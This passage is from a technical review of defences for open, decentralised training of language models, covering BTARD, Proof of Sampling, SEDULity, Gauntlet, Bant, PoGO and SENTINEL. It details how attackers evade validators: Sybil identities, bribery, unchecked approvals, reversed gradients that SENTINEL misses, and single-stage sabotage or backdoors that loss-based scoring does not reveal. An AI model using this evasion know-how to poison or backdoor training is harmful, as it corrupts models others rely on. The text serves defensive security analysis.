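For two identities and T = 10, this chance is about one in a million. But the attacker can keep trying, and with enough extra identities it could gain a temporary majority and use it to ban honest peers. Gorbunov and colleagues address this by increasing T until the chance is negligible. The formula again leaves out approvals by allies. If these are counted and 7 of the 16 trusted peers are attackers, the chance for two identities at T = 10 is about one in 740, and T would have to be 21 to bring it back to one in a million.

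Attackers also have more computing power to spare than honest peers, because they don't need to validate. With two validators among 16 peers, each peer spends an eighth of its steps checking. An attacker can skip this work and copy the target's published hashes into its own record. Seven attackers together save 7/8 of a machine, almost enough to run an eighth identity. At this checking rate, attackers with 46.7% of the computing power could run half of the identities, so honest peers need somewhat more than a simple majority of that power.

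A flood of newcomers could also divert validators' checks from attackers who are already trusted. BTARD therefore considers at most half as many newcomers as trusted peers, and the rest wait in a queue. If the draw picks targets from both groups, eight newcomers alongside 16 trusted peers reduce the chance of catching a trusted attacker from 0.075 to 0.05. With a thousand newcomers, the chance would be about 0.001.

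The queue seems open to abuse because creating an identity is free. If eight fake newcomers publish random hashes, honest validators ban one about every 2.7 steps, and the next fake in the queue takes its place. At that rate, ten thousand fakes could keep honest volunteers waiting for a whole run of 25,000 steps. Choosing from the queue at random wouldn't help much if nearly everyone in it is fake. Requiring a deposit for each identity would make this attack expensive.

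The most serious weakness is that a ban is no longer permanent. A banned attacker can create a new identity, compute honestly until it is trusted, and attack again. With an admission period of 2,500 steps, it could do this about ten times in 25,000 steps. If there are two validators and seven attackers, it would send 13 false gradients on average each time. The total number of false gradients therefore grows with the length of the run.

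BTARD's convergence proofs need this total to be finite, so they don't cover runs that admit newcomers. Gorbunov and colleagues describe the admission rule as a heuristic, and the evidence for it is indirect. In their tests with a fixed list of peers, the model recovered from each attack in less than a thirtieth of the training time. If that also holds for repeated attacks, an admission period lasting a tenth of the training time would leave the model time to progress between them.

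### Why a validator might not check

BTARD's calculations assume that every honest peer carries out its checks. But a peer can otherwise follow the protocol and still approve its targets without checking them. If five of the nine honest peers did this, the chance of catching A would fall from 0.075 to 0.033, and A could expect to send 30 false gradients instead of 13. The other peers wouldn't notice, because an approval looks the same whether or not the validator did the check.

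Paid participants have a reason to skip checks, because checking uses electricity and usually finds no cheating. Economists and blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. Checking wastes money when everyone is honest, but cheating becomes profitable if nobody checks.

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) analyses the dilemma as a game. In its system, as in *TAO*, a submitter's published result stands unless a validator challenges it in time. The submitter and the validator must each choose without knowing what the other will do.

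| | Submitter cheats | Submitter is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Validator checks | Validator gets R − C, submitter gets −S | Validator gets −C, submitter gets −C |
| Validator doesn't check | Validator gets −L, submitter gets B | Validator gets 0, submitter gets −C |

C is the cost of computing the result. S is the deposit the submitter loses if the validator exposes it, and B is the submitter's gain if it gets away with cheating. R is the validator's reward for exposing a cheat, and L is the validator's loss when a false result stands.

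No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the submitter is always honest, the validator saves C by not checking. The submitter then gains by cheating, which makes checking worthwhile again, and that makes honesty the submitter's better choice. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour:

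$$p_{\text{cheat}} = \frac{C}{R+L}, \qquad p_{\text{check}} = \frac{B+C}{B+S}$$

(One statement of the theorem has R + S in the second denominator, but the proof gives B + S.)

For example, let C = 1, B = 5, S = 95, R = 40 and L = 10. The submitter then cheats 2% of the time and the validator checks 6% of the time, so about 1.9% of all results are false and go unnoticed. Roughly doubling the penalty to 195 halves the rate of checks to 3%, because less checking is needed to make the submitter indifferent between cheating and working honestly. The submitter still cheats 2% of the time, because that rate depends only on the validator's costs and rewards.

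BTARD offers no reward for catching an attacker, so R is zero. A volunteer who wants a good model does lose something when a false gradient gets through, but if that loss is smaller than the effort of checking, a self-interested volunteer would never check.

Conway and colleagues propose to catch idle validators with an "attention challenge". The submitter at first keeps its result secret and publishes only a hash. Each validator computes the result and hashes it together with its own address. If the hash falls below a set threshold, the validator must respond, and it pays a penalty G if it doesn't. A validator that hasn't done the computation can't tell whether it has to respond. If a response is required with probability p_t, checking pays whenever

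$$p_t\,G > C$$

In the paper's example, a computation costs $0.001 and a validator must respond to one request in 1,000, so G has to exceed $1. Transaction fees and interest on the locked money add about $0.002 per request, twice the cost of the computation. This overhead grows only with the square root of the computation's cost, so under the same assumptions it would be about $0.06 for a $1 computation. But every validator has to repeat every computation, which would remove most of the benefit of random checks.

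Part of the idea could still help BTARD. A validator could publish a hash of its own number together with the gradient it has recomputed. An idle validator couldn't derive this hash from the target's published hashes, and the target, which has the gradient, could expose a wrong one. A colluding target could still give its ally the gradient.

*VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for running language models on many independent machines, uses a similar defence. Validators commit to their own results before they learn which parts they will have to reveal. Requests for checks also look exactly like ordinary work, so a machine can't choose to skip only the validation.

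### Proof of Sampling

*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) has the protocol decide when to check a result, rather than leaving that choice to the validators. One node computes a result, and with probability p the protocol also gives the task to a randomly chosen validator, which computes it without seeing the first answer. If the answers match, both nodes receive their reward. If not, arbitration decides who was wrong, and the dishonest node pays a penalty. A validator that skips the work would have to guess the answer, so it would almost certainly cause a mismatch and lose money.

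Everyone does best by being honest if

$$p > \frac{C}{(1-r)(R+S)}$$

where p is now the probability of a check, C is the cost of one computation, R is the reward for a correct result, S is the penalty, and r is the share of the network that the node controls. By cheating, the node saves C. It gets caught only if there is a check and the validator isn't an ally, which happens with probability p(1 − r), and it then loses both R and S. The condition says that the expected loss must exceed the saving.

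In Zhang and Wang's example, the reward is 1.2C, the penalty is 150C, and the cheating node controls 10% of the network:

$$p > \frac{C}{0.9 \times 151.2\,C} = 0.00735$$

Checking one result in 136 is enough, which adds less than 1% to the computation. For comparison, the calculated rate of undetected fraud is 0.98% of results in a game like the one from *opML* with the same reward and penalty, if validators net 100C for exposing a fraud.

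The low rate depends on the large deposit. The protocol would have to check about 10% of results with a penalty of 10C, and 93% with no penalty. BTARD checks more often. With two validators among 16 peers, seven of them attackers, p(1 − r) is 0.075, so R + S would only have to exceed 13.3C. That is the total an attacker can expect to save, because it can expect to send 13.3 false gradients and each one saves it the cost of computing a real gradient.

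Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, criticize Proof of Sampling for requiring high deposits while detecting few frauds. In one example, a false result has only a 0.66% chance of exposure, so a node that cheats despite the deposit could expect to submit about 150 before getting caught. That may be acceptable when each result goes to a different user, but in training, all those false gradients would go into the same model.

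### Hidden flags for validators to find

Zhao and colleagues aim for what they call incentive security, which means making sure that nobody can profit by skipping work. A Byzantine-secure system would instead try to detect every attack. To keep validators checking when there are no cheats to find, they have trainers hide "flags" in their work, and they reward validators for finding them.

*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) builds on this idea in a blockchain whose participants train models instead of solving useless puzzles. Each participant locks a deposit, and the system randomly assigns each one to be a trainer or a validator. A trainer divides its task into many stages and publishes its weights after each one. Each validator then recomputes α randomly chosen stages.

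Before each stage, the trainer secretly draws a flag of 0, 1 or 2, usually 0. The flag changes the order of the training examples and therefore the resulting weights. The trainer commits to all its flags with a hash and reveals them only after the validators have reported. A validator first recomputes the stage with flag 0. If the result doesn't match, it tries 1 or 2 at random. If that fails, it reports the remaining flag without testing it, on the assumption that cheating is rare. It earns a bonus for each 1 or 2 it reports correctly. A validator that always reports 0 without checking soon gives a wrong answer and can lose its deposit.

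The untested third option gives cheats a way through. If the trainer skips a stage and claims flag 1, no flag reproduces its result, but half the time the validator tries 2 and then reports 1. Each check therefore catches a false stage only half the time. A trainer that does no work at all passes α checks with probability 1/2^α. If it loses γ times the task reward when caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

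$$\gamma \ge \frac{1}{2^{\alpha}-1}$$

The penalty has to be a third of the reward with two checks, about 3% with five, and about 0.1% with ten. Cao and colleagues prove that the same condition also deters a trainer from skipping only some of the stages, if honest training is profitable and there are at least two checks.

These penalties are much lower than in Proof of Sampling because the validators check parts of every task, and a trainer loses the whole reward for a single false stage. In the main simulation, a task had about 1,000 stages and five validators checked ten each, so checking took about 5% as much work as training, plus the extra attempts to find flags. At the best setting, 86.8% of all computation went into new training. But the simulation used artificial workloads and trained no real models.

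SEDULity's deposits also make false identities expensive. An attacker who wants to approve its own false work needs to control the validators in its group, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could try this by registering many identities. In the simulation, each group had 25 members, five of them validators. An attacker with 10 of the 25 places would have a 0.5% chance of holding all five validator positions. With 20 places, the chance rises to 29%, but the attacker has to lock 20 deposits.

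### When deposits fail to deter

These schemes work only if someone can take a cheater's money. BTARD has no party that holds deposits, so it would need a blockchain or a trusted organization to do so. Zhang and Wang's own application of Proof of Sampling settles disputes by a two-thirds majority vote of all nodes, so it again relies on most nodes being honest. BTARD's accusation procedure could establish guilt without a vote, but someone would still have to enforce the payment.

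Even a blockchain may fail to punish collusion. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes how a large enough coalition can block the transactions that would confiscate its deposits and then withdraw the money. People could still agree outside the system to punish the coalition, and this may be the only effective remedy. *DICE* (2026), a protocol for customizing pretrained models, makes quick withdrawal harder by locking validators' deposits and rewards until they complete a set number of further tasks without being caught. It still requires an honest share of more than two thirds.

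The formulas also assume that r, the share of colluding nodes, stays fixed. But a rational validator may accept a bribe, and an attacker can offer one after the validator has been drawn. *Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026) tested bribery on Bullshark, a protocol that blockchain nodes use to agree on the order of transactions. A single attacker succeeded 38.1% of the time. When it paid three honest validators to ignore the victim's block, it succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% for four real attackers. In the Proof of Sampling example, if bribes raised r from 10% to 90%, the protocol would have to check 6.6% of results instead of 0.735%. Bribing a BTARD validator could be very cheap, because the validator risks nothing by giving a false approval.

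Deposits are weakest against an attacker who gains something outside the system, such as a competitor that wants the run to fail or someone who wants to plant a backdoor. Zhang and Wang's general theorem allows for larger gains from cheating, although their example doesn't include any. If an undetected fraud brings an extra gain V, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{C+V}{(1-r)(R+S+V)}$$

With the same reward, penalty and r as before, a gain V of 100C raises the required checking rate from 0.735% to 45%. Keeping the original rate would require a penalty of about 15,200C instead of 150C. If V exceeds about 1,350C, even checking every result wouldn't deter the attacker, because one validator in ten is an ally.

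SEDULity has the same problem. A trainer could do 999 stages honestly and falsify one, and five validators checking ten stages each would have about a 2.5% chance of catching it. Nobody would do this to save money, because the trainer saves only a thousandth of its costs. But a saboteur who needs only one false stage would succeed about 97 times out of 100, and the penalty needed to deter an idle trainer may be only a few per cent of the task reward.

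## Checks used in runs too large for full recomputation

In BTARD, every peer holds the whole model and sends a gradient after each training step, so a validator can repeat a target's work in a single step. Recent large runs often drop one of these conditions, either by having peers train alone for many steps before they send anything or by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. Some systems for these runs still repeat part of the work, while others use much less computation by testing whether a contribution helps the model or looks normal.

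### What a validator would have to repeat

Contributors trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, over the internet. Each contributor, or peer, took 30 training steps on its own, then sent a pseudo-gradient, the total change in its weights over those steps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* rounds of 20 minutes of training, usually on eight B200 data-centre GPUs per peer, followed by about 70 seconds for exchanging results. A validator would need the same hardware for 20 minutes to recompute one pseudo-gradient.

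This is no larger a share of the group's work than in BTARD. With 17 contributing peers, one extra machine could check each of them about once every 17 rounds, or every six hours. Getting the validator to the right starting point is harder. A peer's result depends on the shared weights, its optimizer's running averages, and the changes it has not yet sent, since peers send only the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096 and save the rest for later rounds. A compressed pseudo-gradient takes about 2 gigabytes, but the peer's own averages and unsent changes, which are needed to reproduce it, would take about 860 gigabytes if stored as 32-bit numbers. Rounding differences between machines can also grow over the 30 steps.

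Pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds one group of consecutive layers (a stage), makes re-checking difficult for a different reason. A worker receives the previous stage's outputs, called activations, and passes its own activations on. The last stage computes the error, and gradients then travel back through the stages. Most workers never see a training example, so a public seed no longer determines their input. To recompute stage 8's activations from public data, a validator would first have to run stages 1 to 7. A false activation also makes the results of honest workers at later stages wrong, so a wrong result at stage 12 doesn't prove that the worker there cheated.

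IOTA, the paid network in which two miners average each slice, divides its model this way and still uses validators that repeat miners' work. After several rounds of training, all the miners that hold the same layers share their full weights and optimizer states. Quinque and colleagues let new miners join at this point and let validators copy a miner's state, which gives the validators the starting point they need to repeat that miner's work. A central orchestrator decides when validation happens. The validator also needs the activations the miner received, and it can confirm that the miner processed them correctly but not that the activations themselves were correct.

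Another check is to duplicate every worker, as Lu and colleagues proposed for pipelines in 2024. According to a comparison in *SENTINEL*, this catches every attack but halves training speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens (pieces of text) per second.

### Scoring an update by its effect on the loss

Covenant-72B used Gauntlet, a system that measures how much an update improves the model instead of recomputing the update. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had developed it for a smaller run on the Bittensor blockchain that anyone could join without approval (*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, 2025). They wanted participants to improve on the standard procedure, for example by processing extra data or tuning their settings, which exact recomputation would treat as cheating.

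A Gauntlet validator takes peer i's update Δᵢ, applies a small part of it to the current weights θ, and measures the model's loss L on a data sample D before and after:

$$s_i(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_i, D)$$

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. A harmful update raises the loss and gets a negative score. The factor β is smaller than the normal step size because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many, and larger steps made the rankings inconsistent.

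Peers keep their updates in online storage that others can read, so a lazy peer could copy somebody else's update and upload it as its own. The copy would lower the loss as well as the original. The validator therefore assigns each peer particular data in each round and calculates two scores, one on a sample of the assigned data and one on random data. A peer that trained on its assigned data should usually improve the model more on that data. The validator records this in a running average μ:

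$$\mu_i \leftarrow \gamma\mu_i + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(s_i(D_{\text{assigned}}) - s_i(D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

An honest peer's μ rises towards 1 if the comparison nearly always favours its assigned data. A copier's result is close to a coin toss, so its μ stays around zero. With γ = 0.9, a copier's μ would typically vary by about 0.23 either way, so the validator needs many comparisons to tell the two apart. A copier that trained briefly on its own assigned data before uploading another peer's update might still pass.

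Loss scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a peer that always works the same way, and the validator has time to score only a few peers per round. It therefore ranks the peers it scored that round and updates their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games. A peer's overall score is its rating multiplied by μ.

The validator also tests more peers with checks that need less computation. It checks whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a few of the peer's weights are close to its own. In the 2025 version, each failure multiplied μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduced it to less than a quarter of its original value.

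Only the updates from the best-scoring peers enter the average. In the 2025 run, the validator scored five peers per round and used the updates of the top 15. At that rate, in a run with 24 active peers, a well-rated peer that turned hostile could send about five bad updates on average before the validator scored one of them. The validator would then lower the peer's rating but not ban it.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single huge update could ruin the average before the sender's rating falls. Covenant-72B reduces this risk by scaling every update relative to the median length, so an update 1,000 times as long as the others has no more influence than they do. Like clipping, this limits the size of a false update but does not correct its direction. If 16 honest peers agree and a seventeenth sends the reverse of their update, the average shrinks by about 12%.

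### What Covenant-72B showed

The contributors trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At least 70 took part over the run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round, and 16.9 had their updates added to the model. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compares the result to a standard model from 2023 or 2024.

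This is good evidence that an open run can produce a useful model at this scale, but weak evidence that Gauntlet stops attackers. The only misbehaviour that Lidin and colleagues report is low-quality updates and suspected copying, which the validator filtered out. On average, 7.5 active peers contributed nothing in each round, but many of them may have been honest, because the system deliberately keeps spare peers and accepts at most 20 updates per round.

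The 2025 paper gives a little more evidence. Limiting the length of updates "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers" in the live run. In a simulation, the ratings also distinguished a peer that processed twice as much data from both an ordinary peer and one that had fallen three rounds behind, but none of the three was trying to damage the model.

Gauntlet also gives one participant a lot of power. Several validators on Bittensor can deposit money and score peers, and the blockchain combines their scores to set payments. But in the 2025 implementation, the validator with the largest deposit alone supplied the list of peers whose updates everyone should use. The Covenant-72B report likewise describes a single validator choosing each round's contributors, so contributors had to trust that validator even though they didn't need to be trusted themselves.

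### Two other checks based on loss

*Bant*, the method that needs only one reliably honest worker, uses a similar test to weight each worker's gradient. A trusted server measures how much each gradient lowers the loss on a small trial dataset and sets the weights in proportion. If two gradients lower the loss by 0.02 and 0.01 and a third raises it, the weights are two thirds, one third and zero.

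An honest gradient can raise the trial loss by chance, so the server blends each worker's current weight with its weights from earlier steps. Blending also lets an attacker benefit from its earlier good behaviour, so the server ignores any gradient that raises the trial loss at the current step.

Molodtsov and colleagues tested the method on heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 public recordings as trial data. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. When 80% of the participants used inner product manipulation, three versions of the method detected one heart disorder with an F1 between 0.68 and 0.78. None of the other defences exceeded 0.13, but the networks were small.

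*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) proposes a loss test for a blockchain on which randomly chosen participants train models. The trainer commits to the full model with a hash and publishes a compressed copy that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 32. Verifiers check that this copy has a lower loss than the previous one on a small random sample of data. Later, a random draw selects one piece of the full model, for example 10 megabytes, and the verifiers compare it with the compressed copy. The update becomes final if verifiers holding at least two thirds of the deposits approve it.

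Orlicki estimates that checking would need roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the training computation, but did not measure this in a real run. The full version of a model as large as GPT-3 would take about 700 gigabytes, split into 70,000 pieces, and Orlicki accepts that checking one piece would rarely expose a careful forgery. The trainer also seems to know the test sample before publishing the model, so it could fit the model to that sample instead of training it properly.

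### Comparing signals with a running average

The loss tests apply to updates for a complete model. A pipeline worker sends activations and their gradients, and SENTINEL checks whether these look like what workers at the same stage normally send. Trusted verifier nodes sit between the stages, and all the data pass through them. Each verifier keeps a running average m of the activations h from the d workers at its stage, and another for the gradients:

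$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{h_{t,1} + \dots + h_{t,d}}{d}$$

In the main tests, β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, so the averages mostly reflected the last few steps.

The verifier measures how far each new signal is from the running average in four ways, including the average difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. It compares each distance with the distances from honest work in recent steps. Suppose half of those distances lie between 0.9 and 1.1, with a median of 1.0. The verifier multiplies the width of this range, 0.2, by a factor such as 1.5 and flags any signal whose distance is at least 0.3 from the median. It keeps adjusting the factor to hold the false alarm rate near a target, for example below 1%.

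Each flag counts as one violation, and the fifth leads to a ban. A distance 100 times over the limit causes an immediate ban, while 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. An attacker that cheats only once every 101 steps would therefore never be banned, whereas BTARD's random checks would eventually catch it. But when a verifier flags a signal, it also limits the damage by sending the earlier stages its running average in place of the affected gradients.

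Verifiers at later stages ignore unusual results that follow from a flagged activation, so they don't punish honest workers for an earlier worker's attack. If more than half the workers at a stage look unusual, the verifier treats this as a change in the training data or the model and clears the flags for that step.

The operator must run the verifiers, the first layer and the last two layers on machines it controls. The run also has to start with a warm-up using only honest workers, which lasted 1,000 steps in the main tests. *SENTINEL* argues that this is practical because the verifiers need no GPUs and large runs usually start under the operator's control.

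### Which attacks slip through

The main tests used a language model with about 600 million weights, divided into 16 stages with eight workers each. Two workers at each attacked stage were attackers, and only a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. The table gives some results after 5,000 steps.

| Attack | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
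| None | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Random activations | 100% | 3.827 | 7.778 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| Gradients with noise modelled on ALIE | 79% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Reversed gradients | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped at random | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

SENTINEL stopped most of the attacks that would have ruined the model, usually within about six steps. It missed reversed gradients completely, probably because the gradients' running average is close to zero, so a gradient and its reverse are about equally far from that average.

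*SENTINEL* describes the effect of undetected attacks as negligible, which seems too generous. A loss of 3.990 instead of 3.819 means the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average. Under the convergence proof, undetected attackers can also keep the model away from the best result by an amount that depends on the detection threshold. Because these attackers are never banned, this error does not fade in a longer run, unlike the effect of BTARD's attackers, which can.

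The paper's introduction gives an F1 above 90%, but its conclusion gives 85%. When attackers used a mixture of methods against the 600-million-weight model, F1 was between 87% and 90%. In the largest test, with 4 billion weights and 176 workers, F1 was 80%. SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and 95% of the workers it flagged were attackers. The final loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 without an attack.

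In one test on a model with 1.2 billion weights, attackers sent old activations. SENTINEL caught every attacker, but only 37.5% of the workers it flagged were attackers. Attackers made up 37.5% of the workers at the attacked stages, so flagging every worker there would have given the same result.

SENTINEL also caught all the attackers that knew the method, kept their own running averages and tried to push the signals slowly in one direction. Coordinated attacks were harder to handle. Accuracy held when up to 60% of the attackers acted together, but false alarms rose sharply beyond that.

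An honest majority is harder to ensure in a pipeline because every stage needs one. If each worker has a 25% chance of being an attacker, a stage of eight has an 11% chance that at least half its workers are attackers. With 16 such stages, the chance that this happens in at least one is about 86%. The tests avoided this by fixing the number of attackers at each stage. Larger stages reduce the risk. For 16 stages of 100 workers, the bound in *SENTINEL* allows about 490 attackers among the 1,600 workers with at most a 1% chance that any stage lacks an honest majority.

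### Whether random checks come too late

*SENTINEL* rejects random re-checking because some attacks can damage training within a few steps. Random checks do take longer to catch an attacker, who lasts 16 steps on average with one honest check per step for every 16 workers. The cited evidence, however, compares runs protected by SENTINEL with undefended runs. It shows that attackers quickly damage an undefended model, but it doesn't show that random checks would fail to protect one.

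The BTARD tests suggest that early damage need not be permanent. Clipping limited the harm, and the models usually recovered soon after random checks removed the attackers.

Clipping would protect a pipeline less well. Activations from different batches should differ, so pulling them towards a common average would destroy useful information. Workers at the same stage could still clip the weight gradients they average, but one attacker can spoil a batch's gradients at every stage. If a quarter of the workers at each of 13 stages attacked at once and each batch took a random path, only 0.75¹³, or 2.4%, of the batches would avoid every attacker. CenteredClip would receive mostly false gradients even though three quarters of the workers were honest.

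Restoring a saved copy of the model would work better here. A violent attack raises the loss suddenly, so the operator can tell roughly when it began and return to a copy from just before. Workers would lose only the training since then, provided the checks first removed the attackers. Subtle attacks cause no sudden rise, but they do less harm at each step, so random checks have more time to find them. Exact recomputation would expose a reversed gradient at the first honest check, while SENTINEL missed it for the whole run. An operator could therefore use SENTINEL's running averages to stop violent attacks and occasional recomputation to find subtle ones.

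### Proof of cheating or a judgement about quality

BTARD peers can repeat a disputed calculation, so they don't have to trust the accuser. The newer checks measure something else, and their results are harder for others to confirm.

| Check | What a good result shows | What others need to confirm a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| BTARD | The peer computed the assigned gradient | The shared weights, the public data and the seed |
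| IOTA validators | The miner processed its inputs correctly | The miner's earlier state and the activations it received |
| Gauntlet | The update lowers the loss, more so on the assigned data | The model, the updates, the test samples and past ratings |
| *Bant* | The gradient lowers the loss on the trial data | The server's trial data |
| *PoGO* | The compressed model has a lower loss on the sample | The old and new compressed models and the sample |
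| SENTINEL | The signal resembles recent signals from the same stage | The verifier's running averages, thresholds and records |

Participants can download the updates, so they could repeat the calculation behind a Gauntlet score. But a bad score would show only that an update did badly on one sample, which also happens to honest peers. A good score doesn't prove honesty either, because an attacker could add a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged, and tests on the random and assigned data would not reveal it. Recomputation would detect the altered update, but it would also reject a peer whose extra work had improved the model.

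Even honest verifiers may disagree under SENTINEL. In a test on 128 workers with changing routes between stages, 32 verifiers kept separate running averages after the warm-up, so the same signal could pass one verifier and fail another. A banned worker would also have no shared calculation to use in contesting the ban.

A dishonest scorer can also do more harm than a dishonest BTARD validator, which is banned if it makes a false accusation. The leading Gauntlet validator could fill its list of top peers with accomplices. Other peers would still have a strong reason to follow the list, because if a peer averages different updates, its model drifts away from the validator's copy and the peer loses standing.
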